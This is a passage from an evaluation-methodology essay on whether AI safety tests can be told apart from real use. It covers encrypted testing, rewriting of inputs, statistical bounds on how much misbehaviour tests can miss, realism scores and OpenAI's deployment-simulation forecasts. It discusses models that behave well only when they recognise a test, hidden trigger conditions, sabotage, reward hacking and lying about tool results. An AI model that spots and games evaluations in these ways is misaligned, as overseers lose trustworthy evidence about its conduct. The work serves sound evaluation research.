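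If an AI tester did the same, encrypting all prompts, real and test, and running the language model on the ciphertexts, the company that owned the hardware could not tell which prompts were tests, but the model would behave as before. Fully homomorphic encryption guarantees that decrypting the server's output gives exactly F(*x*), and here F is the model. If the model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, the encrypted computation includes the step that recognises tests, and the decrypted reply shows the same good behaviour.

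Chung and colleagues' client trusts F but suspects the computer that runs it, whereas an AI tester suspects F itself. A model must be able to extract a prompt's meaning to answer it, so encryption that hid the meaning from the model would also prevent a useful reply. Self-correction also fails, because nobody knows how to split a request for a refund letter, for example, into two random-looking requests whose answers combine into the letter.

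Encrypted test queries could still help check whether a hosting company serves evaluators one model and customers a cheaper one. The systems that now run language models on encrypted data do not provide this check. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server may try to learn the prompt but follows the protocol, and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same of both parties. Both systems also use the CKKS encryption scheme, which computes with approximate numbers, while Chung and colleagues' proof requires exact results. Fan and colleagues also treat the length of the input as public, so a client hiding tests among real queries would have to pad every query to the same length.

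The computation needed to run a model on encrypted data has fallen quickly but is still far too much for ordinary use. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift encrypted numbers, so engineers must replace the model's other operations with polynomials that approximate them. Each ciphertext also supports only a limited number of multiplications, so the server must refresh ciphertexts regularly, which is slow.

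In 2025 a system called THOR needed 602 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to run BERT-Base, a small model that analyses text rather than writing it. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, cut this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of chip. Larger models take longer:

| System | Task with Llama-3-8B | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Process a 128-token input | 366.4 s on one H100 |
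| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Read a 128-token prompt | 94.5 s on one H100; 21.6 s on eight RTX PRO 6000s |
| Yu and colleagues, February 2026 | Write one token of the reply | Under 100 s on a GPU |

Llama-3-8B is a small model by current standards, and 128 tokens is only about a hundred words. At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token reply would take more than eight hours.

### Disguising real inputs as well as tests

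A weaker disguise might still be useful. A company could pass every real message through a rewriting program before its model reads it, and testers could pass their test messages through the same program. The rewriting would leave the meaning readable but could remove many other clues, such as spelling, layout and tone.

Such a step cannot make the tests easier to recognise, except by doing some of the computation needed to distinguish them. If a distinguisher succeeds on rewritten messages, another can succeed on the originals by rewriting each message first and then applying the same rule. The step can also remove differences that nobody has identified. In the earlier typo example, a tester who added typos to the tests still had to guess which words real users misspell. If a spelling corrector fixed every message in both the tests and real use, no rule based on typos would work, and the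 tester would not have to learn anything about how real users type.

There seems to be no published proposal to do this. Researchers do rewrite test inputs, but they leave the real ones alone:

- *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 turned competition mathematics problems into a student's requests for homework help, with slang and typos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could then barely tell them from ordinary conversations, though it sometimes noticed that a careless student had typed flawless mathematical notation.
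- In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a model wrote seven versions of each test prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a classifier scored as most like deployment.
- Burden and Petrova, in *Deval*, turn benchmark questions into conversations of several turns while keeping an answer that can be graded.

Rewriting only the test prompts tends to leave clues like the flawless notation, because the rewriter has to imitate every habit of real users. Here it changed the prose but kept the mathematics intact. Converting the notation in both test and real prompts to one standard form would have removed that clue.

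The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* comes closest to using a common step for tests and real use. The institute's researchers ran both their test scenarios and a set of real coding tasks through the same simulation software, once with the open-source version and once with their own improved version, to find out whether the model's suspicion of being tested came from the task or the environment. This measured the problem without changing the form of the real sessions that the institute's engineers received.

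A company that wanted the benefit in deployment would have to keep rewriting the model's real inputs for as long as it relied on the test results, because they would otherwise go back to their old form. It would have to run an extra step on every message and accept that the step sometimes changed the message's meaning. For an agent, the step would also have to cover tool results, which leave little room for rewriting. A coding assistant, for example, needs the exact contents of a file, including the typos in its variable names.

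Rewriting also cannot hide the task. Suppose 40% of test sessions give the model an opportunity to sabotage its user's work, and one real session in a thousand does. A rewriter that preserves the task preserves that opportunity, so guessing "test" whenever sabotage is possible keeps its advantage of 0.399, however thorough the rewriting. Encryption avoids this limit because the server can process the question without decrypting it.

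## How much distinguisher advantage is tolerable

Testers cannot hide a language model test behind encryption, so some distinguisher will usually have an advantage. How much advantage testers can accept depends on how much harm could go unnoticed. If a model misbehaves more often in real use than in tests, its behaviour is in effect a distinguisher, so limiting the advantage of any distinguisher also limits how much extra misbehaviour the tests can miss.

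### A misbehaving model is a distinguisher

A grader is any procedure, usually another model, that reads an input and the tested model's response and flags misbehaviour. Suppose the tested model and a grader play the guessing game together:

1. The referee supplies an input from D or T.
2. The tested model responds to it.
3. The grader reads the input and the response.
4. If the grader flags misbehaviour, the pair answers "real". Otherwise it answers "test".

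The probability of answering "real" on a real input, *r*, is now the rate of flagged misbehaviour in deployment, and *f* is the rate in tests. The pair's advantage is therefore the difference between the two rates. If every distinguisher in the class has an advantage of at most α, and the class contains this pair, then

misbehaviour rate under D ≤ misbehaviour rate under T + α.

Swapping the two answers shows that the tests cannot overstate the real rate by more than α either. The argument doesn't depend on why the rates differ. The model may detect signs of a test, or it may just respond badly to something that only real users write.

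A tester who could run the model and grader on real inputs would measure the real rate directly and wouldn't need the tests. The bound helps a tester who can't do that, typically because the company hasn't released the model, but who has other reasons to believe that every distinguisher in the class has a small advantage. Monitoring after release can refute that belief. If the real rate exceeds the test rate by more than α, the model and grader together form a distinguisher with an advantage greater than α that nobody had found before.

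The computing budget has to cover the model and the grader together. Williams and colleagues, for example, graded responses with a reasoning model at high effort, which may have used more computation than writing the responses did. The bound also covers only what the grader can flag. If a model hides a flaw in a program so well that the grader always misses it, both measured rates are zero, so the bound holds but gives no information about the flaw.

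The grader must also apply the same standard to both settings. If deleting a real database counts as misbehaviour, deleting a fake one must too, even though it harms nobody.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a similar bound for a model with unlimited computing power. The bound uses mutual information, *I*, which measures how much the model's observations reveal, on average, about whether it is in a test. If the largest possible loss is B, the expected losses in tests and in deployment differ by at most B × √(2*I*). The proof works only if an action has the same loss in both settings, although the paper's definitions allow the loss to differ. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the same bound on how far the model's actions can differ between the two settings.

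In the typo example from the first section, *I* is about 0.059 and the limit is 0.34, somewhat looser than the statistical distance of 0.25. For the fake access tokens, *I* is close to its maximum of 0.69, so the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out, even though no feasible procedure could exploit the difference. The computational version of the bound handles this case correctly.

An example in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* shows that the gap can be as large as the advantage allows. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. The bridge always has guardrails in tests, but only half the time in deployment. An agent that takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing does so in 0% of tests and 50% of real runs. The rule "no guardrails means real" has an advantage of 0.5, which equals the gap between those two rates.

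Machine learning has an older bound of this kind, for developers who train a classifier on one distribution and use it on another. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that the classifier's error on the new distribution is at most the sum of three terms:

- its error on the old distribution;
- the largest advantage of any distinguisher that checks whether two classifiers from a given class disagree about an input;
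- λ, the lowest total error on both distributions that any single classifier in the class could achieve.

The second term corresponds to α and, like α, depends on a limited class of distinguishers. The λ term is needed because the correct labels might follow different rules in the two settings, and the developer has no labels for the new one. In an AI test, the grader labels behaviour by the same rule in both settings, so λ drops out. If the grader can't recognise the misbehaviour, the tester has the same problem as the developer.

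### What a clean test result allows

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 independent tests and the grader flags nothing. If the misbehaviour rate under T were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3 in 10,000. For *n* tests with no flags, the limit is about 3/*n*.

With α = 0.01, the limit for real use is 0.03% + 1% = 1.03%, or up to 10,300 cases in a million uses. The uncertainty from the finite number of tests contributes only 300 of those cases, and the advantage contributes the other 10,000. The table gives the limit for other combinations, in cases per million:

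| Clean tests | Limit under T | Limit under D, α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,900 | 19,900 | 10,900 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 10,300 | 1,300 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 10,003 | 1,003 | 103 |

Going from 10,000 tests to a million barely changes the limit if α stays at 0.01. A tester gains little from running many more than 3/α tests (300 here), so they would do better to spend the money on making the tests more realistic.

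The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when an auditor generates thousands of variations on a few themes. If 10,000 tests consist of 200 near-copies of each of 50 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests, and the limit under T would be about 6%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, avoid the assumption by building the assessor's doubts about independence into the calculation. They derive conservative limits for a system that has passed all its tests.

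To find a tolerable α, we can work backwards from the harm. If a product will have N uses and its owner can accept K bad cases among them, the limit under D must be at most K/N, which means

α ≤ K/N − 3/*n*.

K is the total harm the owner will accept divided by the harm per case. The coding assistant specified earlier might falsely report that it had run tests. If the company's engineers run 20,000 sessions a month, each false report wastes half an hour, and the company will accept 200 wasted hours, then K is 400 and K/N is 2%. After 10,000 clean tests, α can be at most 0.0197.

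The illustrative specification allowed an advantage of 0.05 on five sessions together. A distinguisher that receives five sessions can ignore four of them, so the advantage on one session is also at most 0.05, but it could be that high. An advantage of 0.05 on each session would permit 1,000 false reports a month that could not be predicted from the tests, more than twice what the company can accept.

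Heavier use or worse harm makes the requirement much stricter. If an agent runs ten million sessions a month and its owner can accept at most one in which it wipes a customer's data, then α has to be below one in ten million. Nobody could check that by measuring advantages directly, because the required sample grows with the square of 1/α. An accuracy of 0.01 can require 19,200 sessions per side, so an accuracy of one in ten million can require nearly 200 trillion.

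All these limits are upper bounds, since a model may never use its ability to recognise tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made audits for reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task by cheating) much harder to distinguish from real sessions, yet the rate of hacking did not change significantly. This is reassuring about the models they tested, but the next model may react differently.

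### Rare and severe harm

An additive tolerance is far too coarse for rare events. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and they fixed the forecast before looking at the production data for comparison. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. This was their largest error, a factor of 21, which they attribute mainly to differences between their sampling set-up and the real product. The absolute gap is only 0.0003, about a thirtieth of a tolerance of α = 0.01, so a tester using that tolerance would have counted the forecast as accurate. Williams and colleagues report their errors as factors largely for this reason, and most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five.

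A bound on the factor needs a different condition, based on the likelihood ratio, D(*x*)/T(*x*), which is how many times more probable an input *x* is in real use than in tests. Suppose the ratio is at most *c* for all inputs except an exceptional set, and that real inputs fall in this set with probability at most β. We can split the real misbehaviour rate into two parts. On the ordinary inputs, D(*x*) is at most *c* × T(*x*), so the misbehaviour there adds up to at most *c* times the test rate. On the exceptional inputs the model might misbehave every time, which adds at most β. Together,

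misbehaviour rate under D ≤ *c* × misbehaviour rate under T + β.

With *c* = 2 and β = 0, the 10,000 clean tests now limit the real rate to 600 cases in a million instead of 10,300. If β is one in 100,000, the limit is 610. More tests would keep lowering the limit, and a million clean tests with the same β would bring it down to 16.

A ratio of 2 allows the test and real distributions to differ substantially. Suppose half of the test inputs are fresh draws from real use and the other half are obviously staged. A distinguisher that spots the staged inputs has an advantage of 0.5, so the additive bound is almost useless. But every real input is at least half as probable under T as under D, so *c* is 2. A model that misbehaves on real inputs will also misbehave on the half of the tests drawn from the same source.

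Clues that give away real use are therefore more dangerous than clues that give away a test, which only waste some of the tests. In the typo example, typos are six times as common in real prompts as in tests, so *c* is 6 and the clean result limits the real rate to 18 in 10,000, whereas the additive bound with an advantage of 0.25 allows 25%.

This also helps with the problem from the end of the previous section, where 40% of tests but only one in a thousand real sessions gave the model an opportunity for sabotage. Suppose the staged opportunities match the real ones in everything except how often they occur. Each opportunity is then 400 times less probable in real use than in tests. Sabotage requires an opportunity, so the real rate of sabotage is at most 1/400 of the test rate. After 10,000 tests without sabotage, the upper limit on the real rate is below one case in a million sessions.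 A model that treats every such opportunity as a test will also refrain from sabotage in the real ones, because its inputs are the same in both.

The argument depends on staged opportunities matching real ones. If some detail marks out every real opportunity, they all move into the exceptional set and β becomes 0.001, which allows 1,000 cases in a million. The argument also covers only one session at a time, and a model with memory could detect that opportunities for sabotage had become suspiciously common. Still, it's a reason to stage rare dangers. OpenAI's summary of its simulation method similarly assigns rare but severe risks to targeted evaluations, and risks above a certain prevalence to simulated deployment.

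Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data, has a condition of the same form. Adding or removing one person's record may multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. So *c* corresponds to e^ε and β to δ, and *c* = 2 gives an ε of about 0.69. A statistician can guarantee the condition by adding the right amount of random noise to the results, but a tester has to establish it for a distribution of real use that nobody designed.

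The multiplicative condition also has a computational version, which requires that for every distinguisher in the class, the probability of answering "real" on a real input is at most *c* times the probability on a test input, plus β. Applying this condition to the tested model and its grader gives the bound directly. The computational version works better for the fake access tokens. The pseudorandom generator could never produce most of the real tokens, so their likelihood ratios are infinite, but no feasible procedure could exploit that difference.

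Software engineers face a similar problem with protection systems, which must work whenever they are needed. Ideally, engineers would test each class of demand in proportion to how often it will occur. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a confidence bound for cases where the proportions in testing differ from those in operation. An engineer may be able to list the classes of demand on such a system, but nobody has a list of the kinds of prompt a chatbot will receive, so *c* and β are much harder to justify for a chatbot.

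### What published realism scores imply

Researchers usually report a realism win rate or an AUROC, and rarely an advantage. The realism win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons that the tests win. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so a classifier that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, connected AUROC with statistical distance while studying how to tell AI-written text from human writing. Their theorem holds for any two distributions. If TV is the statistical distance,

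AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

To see why, suppose the classifier labels a transcript a test when its score passes some cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes both the share of tests it correctly flags and the share of real transcripts it wrongly flags. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. At every cut-off, the first share exceeds the second by at most TV. The curve therefore never rises above a line that runs TV above the diagonal until it reaches 1 and is flat from there. The area under that line is ½ + TV − TV²/2, so AUROC can be no larger.

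For people who want to catch AI-written essays, the formula is discouraging, and *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, presents it as an impossibility result. A tester can use it the other way round. Rearranged, it gives the smallest distance that is compatible with an observed score:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)).

It applies to side-by-side judging as well. The best possible judge of a pair would compare the two likelihood ratios, and the share of pairs that it got right would be the AUROC of the likelihood ratio. Any other judge does no better. So if a judge is right in 95.4% of pairs, the distance is at least 1 − √0.092, or 0.70, and if it is right in 67.2%, the distance is at least 0.19. Those are the results of Kissane and colleagues before and after they gave their auditor material from real deployments. Ahlqvist and colleagues have newer figures, from before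 and after the auditor refined its moves with the target model's criticism:

| Tests | Win rate before | Distance at least | Win rate after | Distance at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | 4.6% | 0.70 | 32.8% | 0.19 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues: Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 0.55 | 26% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0.80 | 7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0.86 | 6% | 0.65 |

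Even the best of these is far above 0.01, the distance at which no judge could be right in more than 51% of pairs. Some of the distance may come from subject matter, since Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their audits with only 20 transcripts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Statistical distance allows unlimited computing power, so a tester may also want to know how well the judge itself could classify a single transcript. A version of the hybrid argument gives a lower bound. The judge can compare the unknown transcript with a known test, placed first or second, whichever works better. If the judge is right in a share *p* of pairs containing one test and one real transcript, its advantage on a single transcript is at least *p* − ½. This bound is 0.45 for the unimproved audits of Kissane and colleagues and 0.17 for the improved ones. A model that remembers an old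 test from its training data could make the same comparison.

These conversions give only a lower bound on the distance. A low win rate proves that the tests are recognisable, but a win rate near 50% may come from either good tests or a bad judge. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. Position changed the average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the second transcript will produce a 50% win rate on any tests.

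A perfect judge wouldn't settle the matter either, because a win rate is an average. Williams and colleagues' simulated coding sessions reached 49.5%. Here are two situations in which the best possible judge would produce exactly that figure:

- In one, 99% of real inputs are perfectly matched by the tests, and the other 1% contain something that never occurs in a test. The judge is certain in 1% of pairs and has to guess in the rest, so it is right 50.5% of the time.
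- In the other, there is no giveaway at all. Half of the possible inputs are 2% more common in real use than in tests, and the other half are 2% less common. A judge that always picks the more typical input is again right 50.5% of the time.

The statistical distance is 0.01 in both cases. But without a giveaway, *c* is 1.02 and β is 0, so 10,000 clean tests limit the real rate to 306 cases in a million. When 1% of real inputs are unmistakable, β is 0.01, and the same tests limit the rate only to about 10,300 in a million. A model that misbehaved only on those inputs would never do so in a test. For rare harms, then, a tester needs to know whether any real inputs lack a counterpart among the tests, and can't tell from the win rate.

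### What outputs alone cannot reveal

Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proves that in some cases no analysis of the test results can give a much tighter limit than the additive bound. In the paper's setting, the tester sees only the model's outputs and has no access to D. The model may contain the kind of condition described in the first section, which holds for at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of real ones. When the condition holds, the model's expected loss changes by L.

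The proof compares a safe model with one that contains the condition. If the condition never holds during *m* independent tests, the two models give the same outputs, and this happens with probability at least (1 − ε)^*m*. Any method of estimating the deployment risk then has to give the same answer for both models, although their risks differ by at least δL. For at least one of them, the expected error is at least

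(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*.

Suppose the condition holds for one test input in 100,000 and one real input in 100, and the model always misbehaves when the condition holds, so that L = 1. With 10,000 tests, the chance that the condition never holds is about 90%, and the expected error is at least (0.01/4) × 0.905, or about 2,260 cases in a million. The factor of 4 makes this lower bound loose. Someone who saw a clean result and guessed 5,000 cases in a million, halfway between the two models' true rates of zero and 10,000, would be wrong by 5,000 whichever model was tested.

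A distinguisher that checks the condition has an advantage of almost 0.01, so this case is just within a tolerance of α = 0.01. A tighter argument alone therefore cannot reduce the ceiling from 10,300 to a few hundred. The tester also needs additional information, such as a limit on the likelihood ratio, samples of real use or access to the model's internals.

Another of Srivastava's theorems covers testers who choose each input based on earlier outputs. If the inputs that satisfy the condition are scattered at random, choosing inputs this way doesn't help find them, and the error is at least (εL/4) × (1 − *m*ε). This bound is much weaker because it depends on ε instead of δ. In the same example, it is about two cases in a million.

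A computational theorem also shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a model can misbehave on every real input while no efficient tester who sees only its outputs can tell it from a safe model with more than a negligible advantage. The tester must also be unable to compute the condition that triggers the misbehavior, because otherwise they could build an input that satisfies it and watch the model misbehave.

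These are worst-case results about models built for the purpose, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models contain such conditions. The proofs for output-only testers also assume that the bad model behaves exactly like the safe one whenever the condition is absent, so its outputs can't reveal the difference in those cases.

The computational theorem doesn't contradict the additive bound, because the tested model can evaluate the condition even though the tester cannot. The model and a grader together can distinguish real inputs from tests almost perfectly, so any class of distinguishers that contains both can tell these tests from real use, though a class limited to the tester's own tools might not be able to.

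## Obtaining samples of real use

Measuring a distinguisher's advantage requires a sample of D. The coding-assistant specification, for example, called for about 3,850 real sessions. Usually only the company that runs a model has such sessions, and even that company has none for a model it hasn't released. The closest approximation so far is OpenAI's deployment simulation (Williams et al., June 2026), which gives a new model the conversations that users had with an old one.

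### Why testers can rarely sample D

Testers want results before a new model is released, when it has not received any real inputs. They can reuse the previous model's inputs, but later messages in a conversation depend on the model's earlier replies. If the old model answered a request incorrectly, the user's second message may be a complaint that the new model would not have received.

A company can get real inputs early by letting a few people use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The inputs were true draws from D, but the failures also happened in real use rather than in a test.

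Users and tools also change with the model. People may bring harder tasks to a more capable model, and the company may connect it to new services at the same time. Williams and colleagues also list world events, seasonal patterns and changes in privacy rules as sources of change. Privacy rules can affect what conversations a company is allowed to reuse.

Privacy terms prohibit even the company from using some real conversations. Suppose these make up a share *q* of the total. A sample that matches the rest perfectly can still be at a statistical distance of up to *q* from D, because the excluded conversations may be unlike any of the others. With *q* = 0.2, a model that never misbehaved in the permitted conversations could misbehave in up to 20% of all uses. Collecting more permitted conversations would not lower that limit.

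Outside evaluators seldom see real conversations. AI companies do give them access to models. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside tests often took place on the final version, shortly before release. But an evaluator who only has access to a model can run tests on it without having a sample of D to compare them with.

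Even a complete log isn't enough to rerun an agent's session with a new model. The log of a coding session contains the commands the old model ran and their results. If the new model opens a different file, its contents may not be in the log, and the file may have changed since. The session may also have depended on a database, a website or a network fault that no longer exists. In their coding experiments, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools.

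### Replaying conversations with a new model

A chatbot is easier to simulate, because the log contains most of what it reads. The method, prefix resampling, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from the old model's recent conversations.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix), and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
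4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Then fix a grading prompt for each kind, new or known, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a week's meal plan, received one, and then mentioned a nut allergy. If the user's second message is sampled, GPT-5.4 receives the original request, GPT-5.2's meal plan and the message about the allergy, and generates its own reply.

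If the model reads only the prefix, T is exactly the distribution of the old model's inputs in the sampled traffic, so even a distinguisher with unlimited computing power could not tell the two apart. The remaining difference is between the old model's traffic and the new model's, partly because the old model wrote the earlier replies. If the model also uses tools such as web search, the setting has to supply fresh results, which may be unrealistic.

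The method simulates only one reply. Simulating more turns would also require simulating the user, and Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that adding turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 series. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Besides the enterprise customers and file attachments mentioned earlier, they left out:

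- users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models;
- Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history;
- OpenAI's own employees;
- developers who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface;
- users of Codex, except in a separate experiment on employees' coding sessions.

The main forecasts therefore don't cover a user uploading a contract and asking what it means, or any product another company has built on OpenAI's models.

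### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool results, and used GPT-5 as the grader. They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One relied on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. The other assumed each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

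The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the cases that Challenging Prompts covered. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content, where the unsafe rate on those prompts stayed at zero from one model to the next and so gave no prediction. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

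Thirteen cases is a small sample, and just four of them come from GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. They filed a first set of forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced them in April, after the release but before looking at the real rates.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. These examples, in cases per 100,000 replies, show why:

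| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first two rows the model's behaviour changed a lot, and the simulation predicted the change well. In the next two it changed little, and the simulation predicted a change that didn't happen. Across all 20 categories, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most when the true change is small. But a tester doesn't know before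 release which behaviours will change.

The last row is the 21-fold miss discussed in the previous section. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. A miss as large as 21-fold is unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases.

GPT-5.4 and its grader together act as a distinguisher, and the gap between each forecast and the real rate is their measured advantage. The largest of the 20 gaps was 195 cases per 100,000, for fabricated facts, so no advantage exceeded 0.002. An advantage of that size is acceptable for a harm that the owner can tolerate in 1% of uses, but it is too large for a harm that must stay below one in 100,000.

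OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. For GPT-5.4, it was meant to catch anything more common than about 3 cases in 100,000. That figure assumes the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only real case so far that supports this assumption is the calculator trick, which the search would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

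### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the real product or because the old prefixes differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after GPT-5.4's release, when they had prefixes from its own conversations.

To measure the effect of the environment, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use. Both use the same model and prefixes, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the environment. To measure the effect of the prefixes, they stayed in the replay environment and compared GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies to prefixes from its own.

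The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues have since corrected the mismatch in sampling software that they suspect was the main cause. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

This result suggests that testing a model on its predecessor's inputs does less harm than one might expect, at least between successive versions of one chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn against extending the result to a model with substantially new tools or abilities. After the trouble with its long-running model, OpenAI concluded that a test should reflect both the distribution and the length of real sessions, which a collection of short conversations can't do when real sessions are long.

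The age of the sample matters too. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a wide window to try to improve coverage, but later concluded that the most recent data might have been better. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain some of this variation.

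### Whether the model could recognise the simulation

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's suspicion of real, simulated and traditional test conversations in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each whole conversation and classified it as real or a test. Two monitors searched the model's reasoning, one for statements that someone was testing its alignment and the other for any thoughts about oversight, which the researchers call metagaming.

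| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector's advantage in telling simulated from real traffic was only 0.0026. With more than 200,000 conversations of each kind, a difference of that size is probably not due to chance, but the real conversations looked slightly more like tests than the simulated ones did. Many of the detector's false alarms were conversations in which users tried out the model's abilities or asked for help with schoolwork. It usually recognised traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

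These figures are very good, but they come from a favourable case. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so the traffic had not shifted and it had written the earlier replies itself. In a real forecast, the new model reads its predecessor's conversations. The detector was also only prompted, not fine-tuned.

### Substitutes for private logs

Testers without logs can apply the same method to public conversations. The best-studied source is WildChat, a collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the website Hugging Face to people who agreed to have their anonymised conversations published.

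Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replay 100,000 of these chats. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for conversations that were two to three years old. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Forecasts from it correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

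The average hides much larger errors for some kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, singled out six kinds that seemed most connected to agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work in which such failures arise.

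WildChat also leaves out people who would not let strangers read their conversations, so it probably lacks many of the more sensitive uses. Newer models may have been trained on these public chats.

Outside testers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their grader, the average WildChat error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

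WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may not work as well for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of the chats with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because WildChat picks up a tendency that also produces serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures. A matching ranking doesn't show that WildChat predicts how often another company's product misbehaves.

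Donated coding transcripts could provide some of the agentic work that WildChat lacks. The British AI Security Institute used real coding sessions from its own engineers. Sessions from one employer leave out other kinds of programmers, and a wider appeal for donations would miss people whose employers forbid them to share code. Donors may also hold back sessions that went embarrassingly wrong, which are among those safety testers need most. A new model also can't continue the work realistically unless donors include the files as they were at the time of the session.

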